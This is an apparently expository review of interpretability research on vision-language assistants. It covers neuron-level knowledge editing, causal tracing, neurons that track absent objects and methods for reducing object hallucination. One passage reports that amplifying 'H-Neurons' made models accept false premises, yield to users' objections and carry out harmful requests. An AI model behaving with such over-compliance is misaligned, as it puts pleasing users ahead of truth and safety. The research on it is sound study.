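2. It looks up the neuron's output row w and the unembedding columns of the two words, v₀ for "cat" and v₁ for "monkey".
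3. It searches for a change Δw to the output row that makes the following loss as small as possible, where w′ = w + Δw:

   loss = o(w′·v₀ − w′·v₁) + β‖Δw‖

4. It does this by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves Δw a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The penalty weight β is 4, the step size is 0.001, and there are 1,000 steps.
5. It adds the resulting Δw to the neuron's output row.

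The first term of the loss is the neuron's direct contribution to "cat" minus its contribution to "monkey", so lowering it shifts the neuron's contribution from "cat" towards "monkey". The second term penalises large changes to the weights, because they could interfere with other words. Once the algorithm has the activations, it takes little compute because it doesn't need to run the model again. Unlike methods that suppress a neuron only while the model runs, it changes the weights permanently.

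Both assistants described one photograph as a white cat sleeping in a tree before the edit and as a white monkey sleeping in a tree after it. Pan and colleagues also tried "clock", "iPhone", "food" and "computer" as targets, and the new word appeared every time.

For four of the five targets, InstructBLIP repeated its original caption with one noun replaced, describing a clock, some food and a computer as "sleeping in a tree". The model apparently still recognized a sleeping animal but used the wrong word for it. LLaVA changed more of the sentence, describing an iPhone lying on a tree stump and a computer mouse resting on a branch. Even so, the edit may have changed only the name, because a language model continues a sentence to fit the words already in it. Asking the edited model whether the picture shows an animal would help show whether the edit changed anything else.

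In the 2023 preprint, LLaVA's caption for "clock" was garbled: "a clock clockwise, a clock on a tree, and a clock in a tree." The version published in 2024 replaces it with a fluent one.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether an edit carries over to other pictures. They changed "bird" to "cat" in LLaVA using a photograph of a bird on a beach, then showed the edited model a photograph of a different bird standing in a puddle on a city street. The model described a cat sitting in a puddle. When they changed "bird" to "horse", it described a horse in a pond surrounded by leaves, so more than the noun had changed. Both edits left the caption for a picture of a river with a waterfall unchanged.

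The transfer to a second bird shows that at least some of the edited neurons are active for both photographs. The river result is encouraging but easy to achieve, because "cat" is rarely a likely next word in a description of a river, and an edit could make it much more likely without it appearing in the output. A picture of a dog or a squirrel, or a text-only question about birds, would be a harder test. The main text of the preprint presents these edits as individual examples and gives no success rate over many pictures.

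*Towards Neuron Attributions in Multi-Modal Large Language Models* also proposes knowledge editing as a practical use for its neuron scores.

### What the edit adds to a neuron

We can work out what the algorithm does to a neuron without running it. Let D = v₁ − v₀ be the difference between the two words' unembedding columns, and d its length. At each step, gradient descent changes Δw by

0.001 × (oD − 4Δw/‖Δw‖)

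The first part always points along D and has length od. The second part points toward zero and always has length 4, because the penalty uses the length of Δw rather than its square. If od is greater than 4 and Δw starts near zero, Δw soon lines up with D and then grows by 0.001 × (od − 4) per step. After 1,000 steps, its length is about od − 4.

Suppose the neuron's activation is 3 and the distance between the two columns is 2. Then od is 6, and Δw has a length of 2. The neuron's contribution to "monkey" relative to "cat" rises by its activation times Δw·D, which is 3 × 2 × 2 = 12. Like the contribution score, this calculation leaves out the final normalisation and any effects on later layers. An increase of 12 multiplies the odds of "monkey" against "cat" by about 160,000. The algorithm repeats this weight change for every top neuron.

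Δw keeps growing even after the model prefers "monkey", because the loss keeps falling as it grows, so 2,000 steps would give a shift of 24 points instead of 12. The shift is also very sensitive to the activation. At an activation of 5 and the same distance, it would be 60 points (10 × 6). With a squared penalty, Δw would settle at a fixed size however many steps were run. In the first example, its length would be 0.75 and the shift would be 4.5 points.

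The formula for Δw doesn't include the original output row w, so the algorithm calculates the same change for neurons that promote "cat", "snow" or punctuation if their activations are the same. Each of these edits would move the direct score gap by 12 points. A successful edit therefore shows that the neuron was active when the model wrote "cat", but gives little evidence about whether the neuron's original function was to name cats.

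A comparison with random neurons would not help. In this example, an activation below 2 makes od less than 4, and the penalty then keeps Δw close to zero. The edit would leave most random neurons almost unchanged, so it would fail on them even if any active neuron could produce the new word.

Choosing the right neurons could still limit side effects. The changed row acts whenever the neuron fires, and in the example it shifts the gap by 4 points per unit of activation. If the neuron's activation falls to 0.1 when the model describes a river, the shift is only 0.4 points. If it stays at 3 for every token, "monkey" always gets a large boost and may turn up where it doesn't belong. LLaVA's garbled clock caption looks like the result of such a constant boost, though too large a change to the row could have the same effect.

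To test whether the choice of neurons matters, researchers would have to apply the same edit to equally active neurons that do not promote "cat", across many pictures. If "monkey" replaced "cat" just as often, the edit's success would not depend on the neurons' label. The label would still be informative if editing the "cat" neurons did less damage to captions of other pictures and to text-only answers.

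### Finding a fact and changing it

The same doubt about editing as evidence had already come up for text-only models. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared where a fact seems to be stored in GPT-J with where it can be changed. They studied whole feed-forward layers rather than single neurons.

They located facts with causal tracing. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. They then rerun the noisy prompt, but at one token they replace the feed-forward outputs of a few neighbouring layers with those from the run without noise. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns. If restoring five layers brings "Seattle" back to 0.462, for example, the effect is 0.5, which suggests those layers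 carry much of the information.

The main method for changing facts was ROME, which rewrites the output matrix of one feed-forward layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. The measure of success was how far the probability of the false answer rose, as a fraction of the maximum possible rise. An increase from 0.02 to 0.99 would score 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99.

Among 652 facts that GPT-J knew, those with a stronger tracing effect at a layer were not edited more successfully there, although they should have been if editing works best where a fact is stored. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. ROME and a related method usually edit layers 4 to 9, and edits there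 worked even though tracing placed many of the facts in other layers.

Part of this may be a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, yet the tracing effect added at most 3.2 percentage points. The clearest positive relationship came when they edited the model to give the correct answer to the noisy prompt used in tracing, but tracing still explained only about 3% more of the variation.

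They propose that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." On this view, tracing can correctly show where information travels during normal operation even if edits elsewhere also change the output. A successful edit is therefore no extra evidence that the researchers have found the right location.

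Hase and colleagues point out that many studies check a location by editing only that location. This does not show whether the edit had to be made there, whether it works better where the localisation is stronger, or whether editing another location would work as well. Pan and colleagues' edit has the same gap, since they changed only the neurons their score selected.

The GPT-J results may not carry over directly to captions or individual neurons, but they suggest caution about assuming that choosing the right place to edit at least limits side effects. Hase and colleagues also scored edits by whether answers about similar subjects stayed the same (for an edit about Paris, a similar subject might be Marseille). Tracing was no better at predicting that score.

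### The same fact with and without a picture

Editing a fact about the subject of a picture is harder than replacing one noun in a caption. Fu and colleagues tested whether such an edit also holds when the question names the subject without showing a picture. They started from a benchmark for editing knowledge in vision-language assistants and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the questions in different forms. In one example, they edit the model to give "Rydberg's penstemon" as the common name of the plant *Abutilon theophrasti*. They then ask for the plant's common name, identifying it by its scientific name, by a picture ("the plant in the photo"), or by both. Three experts checked part of the data and found 95% to 98% of it accurate, depending on the type of question.

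In InstructBLIP, the top-scoring neurons for text-only questions hardly overlap with those for questions with a picture. The neurons for picture questions also lie in earlier layers. Qwen-VL separates the two groups less, with an overlap of around 0.3.

The neurons do not always appear to store the fact being asked about. For a question about the Angora rabbit's country of origin, the top text neuron in LLaVA promotes "country", "USA" and "nations", which would suit any question about countries. With a picture, the top neuron in InstructBLIP promotes "golf", "hole" and "course".

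Fu and colleagues' editing method, DECODE, selects one set of neurons using the text-only question and another using the question in which only the picture identifies the subject. Each set contains the 40 highest-scoring neurons in LLaVA and Qwen-VL, and the top 20 in InstructBLIP. DECODE then adds an adjustable vector to each selected neuron's output row and trains these vectors in two stages, one for each kind of question. Each stage changes only the set of neurons selected with that kind of question.

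The training loss is

−log P(new answer) + λ × KL(edited model, original model)

where KL measures how far the edited model's predictions have moved from the original ones. The weight λ is 0.6 for LLaVA and Qwen-VL and 0.2 for InstructBLIP. Each stage ends after 200 steps or when the first term is low enough. As printed, both terms use the same question, so one rewards a new answer and the other penalises it. The second term was probably meant for unrelated questions, which the dataset also contains.

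Like Pan and colleagues' edit, DECODE changes only output rows. But it runs the whole model during training, so it accounts for later layers and can teach the model an answer of several tokens.

Fu and colleagues compared DECODE with several other methods. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights by ordinary training. SERAC leaves the model unchanged, stores the edits in a separate memory and uses a classifier to decide which questions need them. FiNE (Pan et al., 2025) also selects and edits individual neurons. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly match the new answer, and how similar the model's answers to unrelated questions are before and after the edit (averaged over text-only questions and questions with pictures).

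| Model and method | Text-only question | Question with picture | Similarity of unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, fine-tuning | 98.2 | 99.4 | 26.5 |
| InstructBLIP, SERAC | 28.1 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| InstructBLIP, FiNE | 68.3 | 86.5 | 44.5 |
| InstructBLIP, DECODE | 96.3 | 91.7 | 45.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5, fine-tuning | 99.7 | 100.0 | 20.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5, SERAC | 26.6 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5, FiNE | 92.7 | 97.0 | 31.0 |
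| LLaVA-1.5, DECODE | 94.5 | 91.1 | 55.0 |
| Qwen-VL, fine-tuning | 98.2 | 98.8 | 3.9 |
| Qwen-VL, SERAC | 27.8 | 99.8 | 97.1 |
| Qwen-VL, FiNE | 79.8 | 92.3 | 18.5 |
| Qwen-VL, DECODE | 92.7 | 97.6 | 81.2 |

DECODE has the best balance between changing the intended answer and preserving others. It has the highest average score across all measures, including reworded questions, for all three models, although it only narrowly beats fine-tuning in InstructBLIP (75.7 against 74.4).

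Fu and colleagues attribute the failures on text-only questions to knowledge being stored in separate pathways for text and images. SERAC has by far the largest gap between questions with pictures and text-only questions, but it doesn't edit the model's neurons. Its classifier presumably fails to recognise many text-only questions as relevant, so its gap isn't evidence of how LLaVA stores facts. FiNE's gaps are more informative, at 18 points in InstructBLIP, 12 in Qwen-VL and 4 in LLaVA. Fine-tuning has almost no gap. If it used only questions with pictures, as Fu and colleagues' account of existing methods implies, then it changed the text-only answers too, but it also did heavy damage elsewhere.

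### How far an edit carries over

DECODE's final scores don't measure transfer, because the method trains on both kinds of question. The scores after the first stage do, since at that point the model has trained on only one kind. Fu and colleagues report them for both possible orders:

| Model and training so far | Text-only question | Question with picture |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, text only | 65.9 | 25.8 |
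| LLaVA-1.5, text and then pictures | 94.5 | 91.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, pictures only | 63.9 | 88.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, pictures and then text | 93.5 | 93.8 |
| InstructBLIP, text only | 88.7 | 60.7 |
| InstructBLIP, text and then pictures | 86.8 | 84.0 |
| InstructBLIP, pictures only | 86.7 | 84.0 |
| InstructBLIP, pictures and then text | 96.3 | 91.7 |

In LLaVA, training the visual neurons on questions with pictures also changed 64% of the text-only answers. Training on text-only questions changed only 26% of the answers to questions with pictures. This supports a partial separation, but the pathways cannot be independent. When the text training came first, 66% of text-only answers were correct, and training the visual neurons afterwards raised this to 94%.

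InstructBLIP's results are even harder to reconcile with separate pathways. Its two sets of neurons barely overlap, yet an edit to the visual neurons changed 87% of text-only answers. That figure is uncertain because the "pictures only" scores are within 0.25 points of the "text and then pictures" scores on all six measures that Fu and colleagues report, so one row may be a mistake. The "text only" row doesn't have this problem, and it shows 61% of the edits carrying over to questions with pictures.

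An edit to neurons found using pictures can also change text-only answers, even if those neurons aren't among the top 50 for text. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 when the question comes with a picture and 1 when it doesn't. Its contribution to the text-only answer is a third as large, which can easily push it out of the top 50. But an edit to its output row still affects that answer at a third of its strength. If the edit adds 12 points to the new answer with a picture, it adds 4 points without one, which may be enough to change the answer.

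Fu and colleagues edited the text and visual neurons in separate stages, which gave a better average than editing both sets together or editing the neurons that contribute most when the question has both a picture and a name. They did not test the method on random or equally active neurons, so it is unclear how much choosing neurons by contribution score matters. Another useful test would be to train the text neurons on questions with pictures and the visual neurons on text-only questions. If the edits still worked as well, DECODE's success would come mainly from training on both kinds of question.

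The side effects are also evidence against each fact having a precise location. DECODE changes at most 80 neurons in LLaVA, or 0.02% of its language model's neurons, but the similarity of unrelated answers falls to 55%. The selected neurons must affect much more than the edited fact, as expected of a neuron that promotes "country".

Editing fewer neurons doesn't reliably limit the damage. In a smaller test with LLaVA, text-only answers to unrelated questions were 35% similar to the originals after editing ten neurons per set, compared with 47% after editing thirty. In InstructBLIP, editing ten did less damage than editing thirty (56% similarity compared with 44%). LLaVA may have done worse with ten because each neuron has to change more to produce the new answer.

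One of DECODE's failures involves a problem also seen with the contribution score in captions. Fu and colleagues tried to edit the model's knowledge that the common yellowthroat is a New World warbler. The top text neuron promoted "war", "Ward" and "Walker", and it probably scored highly because "warbler" begins with the token "war". Changing the neuron's output row affected how the model handles words that start this way but did not reliably change its answer about the bird.

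## Neurons whose activity differs when a named object is not in the image

Pan and colleagues made LLaVA call a cat a monkey by editing its weights, but unedited assistants also name things that aren't in the picture. This error, called object hallucination, includes describing an invented object or answering "yes" to a question about an absent one. Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, found neurons whose activity on a word depends on whether the picture shows what the word names. These neurons' activity is a good indicator of whether something is absent, but changing it affects the model's answers only slightly.

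### Two ways to count invented objects

Researchers usually measure object hallucination with POPE or CHAIR. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a bird in the image?" For a photograph of a cat in a tree, the questions might be about a cat, a tree, a bird and a car. A model that answers "yes" to all but the car gets three out of four right and has hallucinated the bird. The absent objects are either chosen at random, common in the dataset ("popular"), or often seen together with the objects in the picture ("adversarial"). The adversarial questions are usually the hardest.

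CHAIR compares free descriptions with a list of the objects in each image. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the two usual formulas:

CHAIR_I = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR_S = sentences with an invented object / all sentences

If a model describes "a cat in a tree with a bird and a fence" and there is no bird, one of the four objects is invented, so CHAIR_I is 25%. For CHAIR_S, a whole description usually counts as one sentence, so the score is 60% if six of ten descriptions contain an invented object.

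Both measures can improve without the model recognizing objects any better. A shorter description, for example, can lower CHAIR. In *Where Hallucinations Live*, Hegde, Liu and colleagues (2026) switched off the first attention layer of Liquid, a model that represents images with a fixed list of codes, and its share of "yes" answers on POPE fell from 78% to zero. It no longer affirmed any absent object, but its descriptions were empty. A method can also improve one measure without improving the other. In VILA-U, a model of the same type, the method that most improved yes-or-no answers did not reduce invented objects in descriptions. Switching off the first attention layer did, lowering CHAIR_I from 10.3% to 7.1%.

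### Comparing words that match the picture with words that don't

Kim and colleagues built a dataset of 600 image pairs that differ in either the subject, the action or the object. In one pair, a dog lies in a meadow in the first image and on a bed in the second. Each image comes with two questions, one that fits it and one that fits the other image. For the meadow image, the correct answer to the question about the bed is "no".

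LLaVA-1.5 7B correctly answered 95.2% of the questions whose answer was "yes" but only 48.0% of those whose answer was "no". When asked an open question instead, such as "What is the dog lying on?", it was right 88.6% of the time. So the model must often recognise what is in the picture and still answer "yes" to a question that contradicts it.

To find neurons that respond to the mismatch, Kim and colleagues recorded every feed-forward neuron at the word that differs ("meadow" or "bed"), using only questions that the model had answered correctly. They used each neuron's full activation, not just its gate's output. They then sorted each neuron's activations into bins and compared the distribution for present things with the one for absent things:

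score = 1 − Σ √(pₖ · qₖ)

pₖ is the share of activations in bin k when the object is present, and qₖ is the share when it is absent. For example, a neuron's activations might fall into three bins, low, medium and high. If the shares are 0.8, 0.2 and 0 for present objects and 0, 0.2 and 0.8 for absent ones, only the middle bin overlaps. The sum is √(0.2 × 0.2) = 0.2, so the score is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A neuron with identical distributions scores 0, and one with no overlap scores 1.

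Kim and colleagues call the high-scoring neurons "visual absence-aware". In LLaVA-1.5 and the other models they tested, these neurons are most common in the middle layers. This is plausible because attention in earlier layers must first move image information to the word's position. These neurons might count as text neurons in the four-way classification by Xu and colleagues.

The neurons also seem to respond to an object's absence more than to the particular word that names it. Their activity was more similar for two different words naming absent objects than for the same word when its object was present and when it was absent. This is partly a result of how the neurons were chosen, because the score selects those whose activity differs between present and absent objects.

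### Reading absence from the neurons

Kim and colleagues next trained a small classifier to predict from these neurons' activations whether a word names something absent from the image. It was 97.0% to 98.8% accurate across six models. But they trained and tested it only on questions that each model had answered correctly. The model's own answers to those questions are therefore 100% accurate, so the classifier's high accuracy doesn't show that the neurons hold any information missing from the answers.

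The results on all questions are more informative. Here the detector replaces the model's answer with "no" if it flags any word in the question and with "yes" otherwise. The table gives overall accuracy in percent, first for the model's own answers and then for the detector's.

| Model | Kim and colleagues' questions | POPE, random | POPE, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 71.6 → 83.5 | 89.7 → 88.1 | 79.8 → 84.8 |
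| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 80.2 → 85.2 | 92.5 → 88.5 | 85.3 → 85.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 7B | 74.7 → 83.0 | 83.4 → 85.5 | 73.8 → 83.1 |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 76.9 → 87.5 | 83.9 → 85.8 | 74.9 → 82.4 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 80.0 → 87.1 | 90.9 → 87.1 | 86.8 → 85.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.5 → 84.6 | 87.1 → 87.1 | 82.2 → 84.0 |

The detector beats all six models on the questions it was designed for, and five of them on adversarial POPE. On random POPE, it beats only two. Its main weakness is flagging too many present objects as absent. For LLaVA-1.5, accuracy on adversarial questions about present objects falls from 90.7% to 78.2%.

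The detector raises LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on Kim and colleagues' "no" questions from 48.0% to 77.5%. It must therefore be right on at least 57% of the questions the model got wrong (29.5 of 52 percentage points). This is good evidence that the model contains information about an object's absence that its answers don't reflect.

This result is weaker evidence that these neurons are special. LLaVA-1.5 answers "yes" to about 74% of the questions, although "yes" is correct for only half, so any correction toward "no" could improve accuracy. Kim and colleagues don't report how well a classifier would do with randomly chosen neurons, or how much accuracy would improve if they simply raised the model's threshold for answering "yes".

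One of their checks also raises doubts about the name. They asked questions that mention something absent but have the answer "yes", such as whether an empty hanger is used for hanging clothes. With the detector in place, three models answered 90% to 98% of these correctly. The detector would have changed the answer to "no" if it had flagged "clothes", so it must usually not have done so, even though there were no clothes in the picture. The neurons may therefore respond to a conflict between the question and the picture rather than to absence itself. The two always occur together in the main dataset.

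The detector can also check descriptions as the model writes them. When it flags a word, the model goes back and replaces it with the next most likely one. This lowered CHAIR_S in all six models, from 60.0% to 58.6% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 65.2% to 49.4% in InstructBLIP. In Qwen2-VL, CHAIR_S fell from 49.2% to 47.2%, but CHAIR_I rose from 22.6% to 23.7%. Kim and colleagues explain that the descriptions got shorter and mentioned fewer objects, so a smaller number of invented objects made up a larger share of the objects mentioned.

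### Switching the neurons off and doubling them

To test whether LLaVA-1.5 uses these neurons, Kim and colleagues took the 100 highest-scoring ones in each of layers 8 to 16. These 900 neurons are about 0.26% of the total. They set the neurons' activations to zero or doubled them at the meaningful words of each question, then did the same with 900 random neurons:

| Change | Accuracy on "yes" questions | Accuracy on "no" questions |
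|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 48.0% |
| Chosen neurons set to zero | 96.0% | 41.5% |
| Random neurons set to zero | 95.2% | 48.5% |
| Chosen neurons doubled | 95.2% | 50.5% |
| Random neurons doubled | 95.2% | 47.7% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 600 questions of each kind. If the test was that size, setting the chosen neurons to zero reduced the number of correct "no" answers by 39, and doubling their activity raised it by 15. The drop is too large to be likely by chance. The increase is less certain, and could be chance if more than about 60 answers changed in total, some from wrong to right and others from right to wrong.

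The random neurons are again a weak control, because they aren't matched for activity.

It is also unclear whether the model became worse at detecting that an object is absent or just less likely to answer "no" in general. When the neurons were set to zero, its "no" answers fell by 14% on questions where "no" was correct (from 288 to 249) and by 17% where it was wrong (from 29 to 24). Either a general shift toward "yes" or the loss of an absence signal that sometimes fires by mistake would produce this pattern. Asking the altered model yes-or-no questions without a picture, such as "Is Paris in Germany?", would help distinguish between these explanations.

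Either way, doubling the neurons' activity gained only 2.5 points on "no" questions, compared with 29.5 for the detector that reads them. Kim and colleagues also found that the neurons fire strongly on words for absent things even when the model wrongly answers "yes". A classifier can use a signal that has little effect on the model's later layers, so accurate prediction doesn't show that the neurons control the answer.

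### Neurons that predict wrong facts

Research on text has found the same gap between prediction and control. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked for neurons that predict when a language model will make a false factual claim. Some of the six models it tested, such as Gemma 3, also accept images, but all the questions were text-only, so the results don't concern object hallucination.

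They sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions and kept 1,000 that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron, they measured the length of the vector it adds, divided by the length of its layer's whole output. They then trained a classifier to recognise wrong answers from these values, with a penalty that sets most neurons' weights to zero. They called the neurons with positive weights "H-Neurons", and these were usually fewer than one in a thousand.

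On new trivia questions, classifiers using H-Neurons were 70% to 84% accurate, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. Most of the H-Neuron classifiers also worked on biomedical questions and on questions about things that don't exist. For Llama-3.1-8B, however, the H-Neuron classifier was less accurate than the one using random neurons on questions about things that don't exist (43.1% against 50.6%).

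Gao and colleagues then multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, give in to a user's objections and carry out harmful requests. They conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to put satisfying the user ahead of truth or safety. The experiment measured compliance, so it doesn't directly show that the neurons cause factual mistakes.

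Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. The classifier could still predict which answers were wrong. For Gemma 3 4B, its AUROC was 0.81 on trivia, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on questions from web searches. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer above a randomly chosen right one, and 0.5 is chance.

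Switching off nine H-Neurons in Gemma lowered its accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Cavus and colleagues say this confirms that the H-Neurons have a causal effect as a group. But the drop from switching off random neurons was more than half as large, and the significance test compares the model without H-Neurons only with the unchanged model. It is also surprising that accuracy fell, because if these neurons produced false answers, switching them off should have made the model more accurate.

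Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found that hallucination neurons had no statistically significant effect on the rate of wrong answers. They selected neurons separately for six subjects, including law, finance and computer code. Setting these neurons to zero in three models changed that rate by only 0.19 percentage points. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the neurons may affect compliance without affecting factual accuracy.

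### One neuron chosen from a group

Cavus and colleagues found less support for the idea that the behaviour is located in these particular neurons. Much of the problem comes from how the classifier selects the neurons. It multiplies each neuron's value by a weight and adds up the results. Training minimises the classifier's errors plus an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values.

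If two neurons, A and B, always have the same value and a classifier needs a combined weight of 2 on them, this penalty is 2 whether A gets all the weight or each neuron gets a weight of 1. With real neurons, the match is never perfect. If A happens to fit the training examples slightly better, the classifier can put all the weight on A. With a slightly different set of examples, all the weight might go to B instead. A penalty on the squares of the weights (L2) leads the classifier to spread the weight over both neurons, because 1² + 1² is only 2, while 2² + 0² is 4.

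A neuron's place on the list therefore doesn't mean that it matters more than the neurons left out. Switching off only A may also change little, because B still carries the signal. Cavus and colleagues checked for this problem in Gemma 3 4B in three ways:

| Questions | Neurons selected | Closely matched by an unselected neuron | Similarity of repeated selections | Also selected with L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
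| Trivia | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| Biomedical | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Web searches | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a close match, meaning a correlation above 0.7 or below −0.7. Close matches may be common in this model, so it would help to know how many randomly chosen neurons have one. For the repeated selections, the researchers resampled the training examples and compared pairs of the resulting lists, dividing the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. For two lists of ten neurons, a value of 0.47 means that about six are on both.

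The classifiers also worked on data for which the procedure selected different neurons. The web-search and biomedical lists shared no neurons, yet the web-search classifier reached an AUROC of 0.81 on biomedical questions, so the information must be available from more than one set of neurons.

Vaddi and Vaddi found much weaker transfer. Their classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.783 on the subject they were trained on and 0.563 on others. Cavus and colleagues compared three sets of similar factual questions, whereas Vaddi and Vaddi's tasks ranged from trivia to judging whether code is vulnerable. On some of these tasks, a classifier could learn which answer the model tends to give wrongly, such as "vulnerable", but that would be useless on another subject.

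### Looking for the same neurons in vision-language assistants

Nobody appears to have tested whether H-Neurons also predict or affect object hallucination, or applied the checks by Cavus and colleagues to the neurons in LLaVA-1.5. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) compares which feed-forward neurons are active in faithful and hallucinated answers, but this can't show what the neurons do. Other studies, such as *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering* (2026), edit activity while the model writes.

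Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, ran a causal test with images, but on whole attention and feed-forward parts of layers rather than individual neurons. In five models, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, they added noise to the image tokens and restored the normal output of one part at a time. They looked for parts whose restoration had a different effect on questions the model answered correctly than on those where it hallucinated.

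Weakening the parts associated with hallucination reduced false "yes" answers on adversarial POPE by 40% to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most two points. Weakening random parts tended to increase false "yes" answers slightly. These percentages are relative, and the absolute changes are smaller. In LLaVA-1.6, the 40% reduction is a fall from 5.0% to 3.0% on a 400-question test, or at most eight answers.

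These results show that changes inside a model can reduce object hallucination, but they don't show which neurons matter, because each feed-forward part contains thousands of them. Liu and colleagues also found that the parts' effects overlap a lot. Restoring a group of parts together had, on average, only 32% of the effect predicted by adding up their individual effects. At that rate, if ten parts each recovered one point alone, all ten together would recover about three.

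Similar overlap among neurons could explain why setting 900 of them to zero in LLaVA-1.5 lowered accuracy on "no" questions by only 6.5 points. Kim and colleagues scored each neuron separately, so closely matched neurons can all be selected, unlike with an L1 penalty. But selecting 100 per layer may still leave out many others that carry the same signal. Researchers could test this by setting more of the high-scoring neurons to zero, with equally active neurons as a control. If accuracy on "no" questions kept falling while the control had little effect, the signal would be spread over many neurons that the model uses. If accuracy levelled off near 41%, the model's remaining correct "no" answers would have to depend on something else.

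## Suppressing units to keep invented objects out of descriptions

Doubling the activity of 900 absence-aware neurons barely improved LLaVA-1.5's answers about absent objects. Most attempts to reduce object hallucination change something other than individual neurons, such as the units of a sparse autoencoder, whole parts of layers, or directions in the weights. Each can lower the number of invented objects, but most also make the model miss more of the objects that are present. There is no good evidence that single units are the best target.

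### Contrasting an image with a noisy copy

*Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering* proposes Contrastive Neuron Steering (CNS). Its "neurons" are units in a sparse autoencoder that the researchers trained on the output of the assistant's vision encoder. For LLaVA-1.5, the autoencoder has about 65,000 units and rebuilds each image feature from at most 20 of them.

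Each unit stands for one direction in the encoder's output, so an experiment that changes a "tennis ball" unit tests a direction that can involve many of the encoder's own units. The experiment can't show that LLaVA has a single neuron for tennis balls, and it provides no evidence about the language model's feed-forward neurons.

Ten of the autoencoder's units were among the 20 most active for every image. The researchers call them "always-on" and found that they respond to general textures and colours. The other active units are "image-specific" and respond to content such as cats or grass. CNS uses this distinction in five steps:

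1. It runs the vision encoder on the image and on a copy with random noise added, and records the units' activations, z for the original and z′ for the copy.
2. It calculates the difference, Δz = z − z′.
3. It sets the difference to zero for the ten always-on units.
4. It replaces the activations with z + λΔz. The researchers got the best results with λ = 1.
5. It turns the new activations back into image features, which continue through the assistant as usual.

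In a photograph of a camera, the camera unit had an activation of 10.6 with light noise and 9.4 at the noise level that worked best for CNS. If the activation without noise was also about 10.6, CNS adds the difference of 1.2 and raises the activation to 11.8. A unit that has zero activation on the original image and 3 on the noisy copy ends up at −3.

CNS thus shifts activations in the opposite direction from noise. It has no information about which objects are in the picture, so if a unit fires by mistake on the original image and noise weakens it, CNS strengthens that mistaken activation.

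On average, the method still helped. It lowered CHAIR_S, the share of descriptions with an invented object, in all five assistants tested, including from 55.1% to 51.2% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 30.2% to 29.2% in LLaVA-NeXT. Accuracy on POPE's yes-or-no questions rose by 2 to 3.5 points. On AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, LLaVA-1.5's descriptions covered slightly more of the real objects (52.4%, up from 51.0%) and contained fewer invented ones. Scores on four general benchmarks also rose slightly.

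Half of POPE's questions are about objects that are present, so the published accuracy and F1 scores are enough to calculate how often the model says "yes" when the object is present and when it is absent. On adversarial questions, CNS raised LLaVA-1.5's correct "yes" rate from about 87% to 92% but lowered its false "yes" rate only from 35% to 34%. On random questions, the correct "yes" rate rose from 87% to 89% and the false "yes" rate fell from 18% to 13%. The two question sets differ only in their absent objects, so the correct "yes" rate should be the same in both. The gap between 89% and 92% suggests some noise in these results.

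The gains may also depend on how the model chose its answers. The CNS experiments drew each word at random according to its probability, which causes more errors than always picking the most likely word. When the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 always picked the most likely word, it scored 88.5% on random POPE questions in *FADE* (Guo, Tang and colleagues, 2026) and 88.3% in *Suppressing VLM Hallucinations with Spectral Representation Filtering* (Ali, Zoabi and Wolf, 2025). Both scores are higher than the 87.8% it reached with CNS. Part of the benefit of CNS could therefore come from raising the probability of answers that were already the most likely.

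### The tennis ball that was not there

The paper's best evidence about single units comes from individual pictures. One shows a tennis player swinging a racket on a clay court, with no ball in sight. LLaVA-1.5 described a ball in the air near the racket, and answered "yes" when asked whether there was one. Unit 3541, which responds to tennis balls, was active. Suppressing it changed the answer to "no".

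This suggests that the mistake began in the vision encoder, before the language model received anything. The player and the racket may have been enough to activate the tennis ball unit. But suppressing the unit pushes the image features away from "tennis ball", so it might have changed the answer even if the mistake had begun elsewhere.

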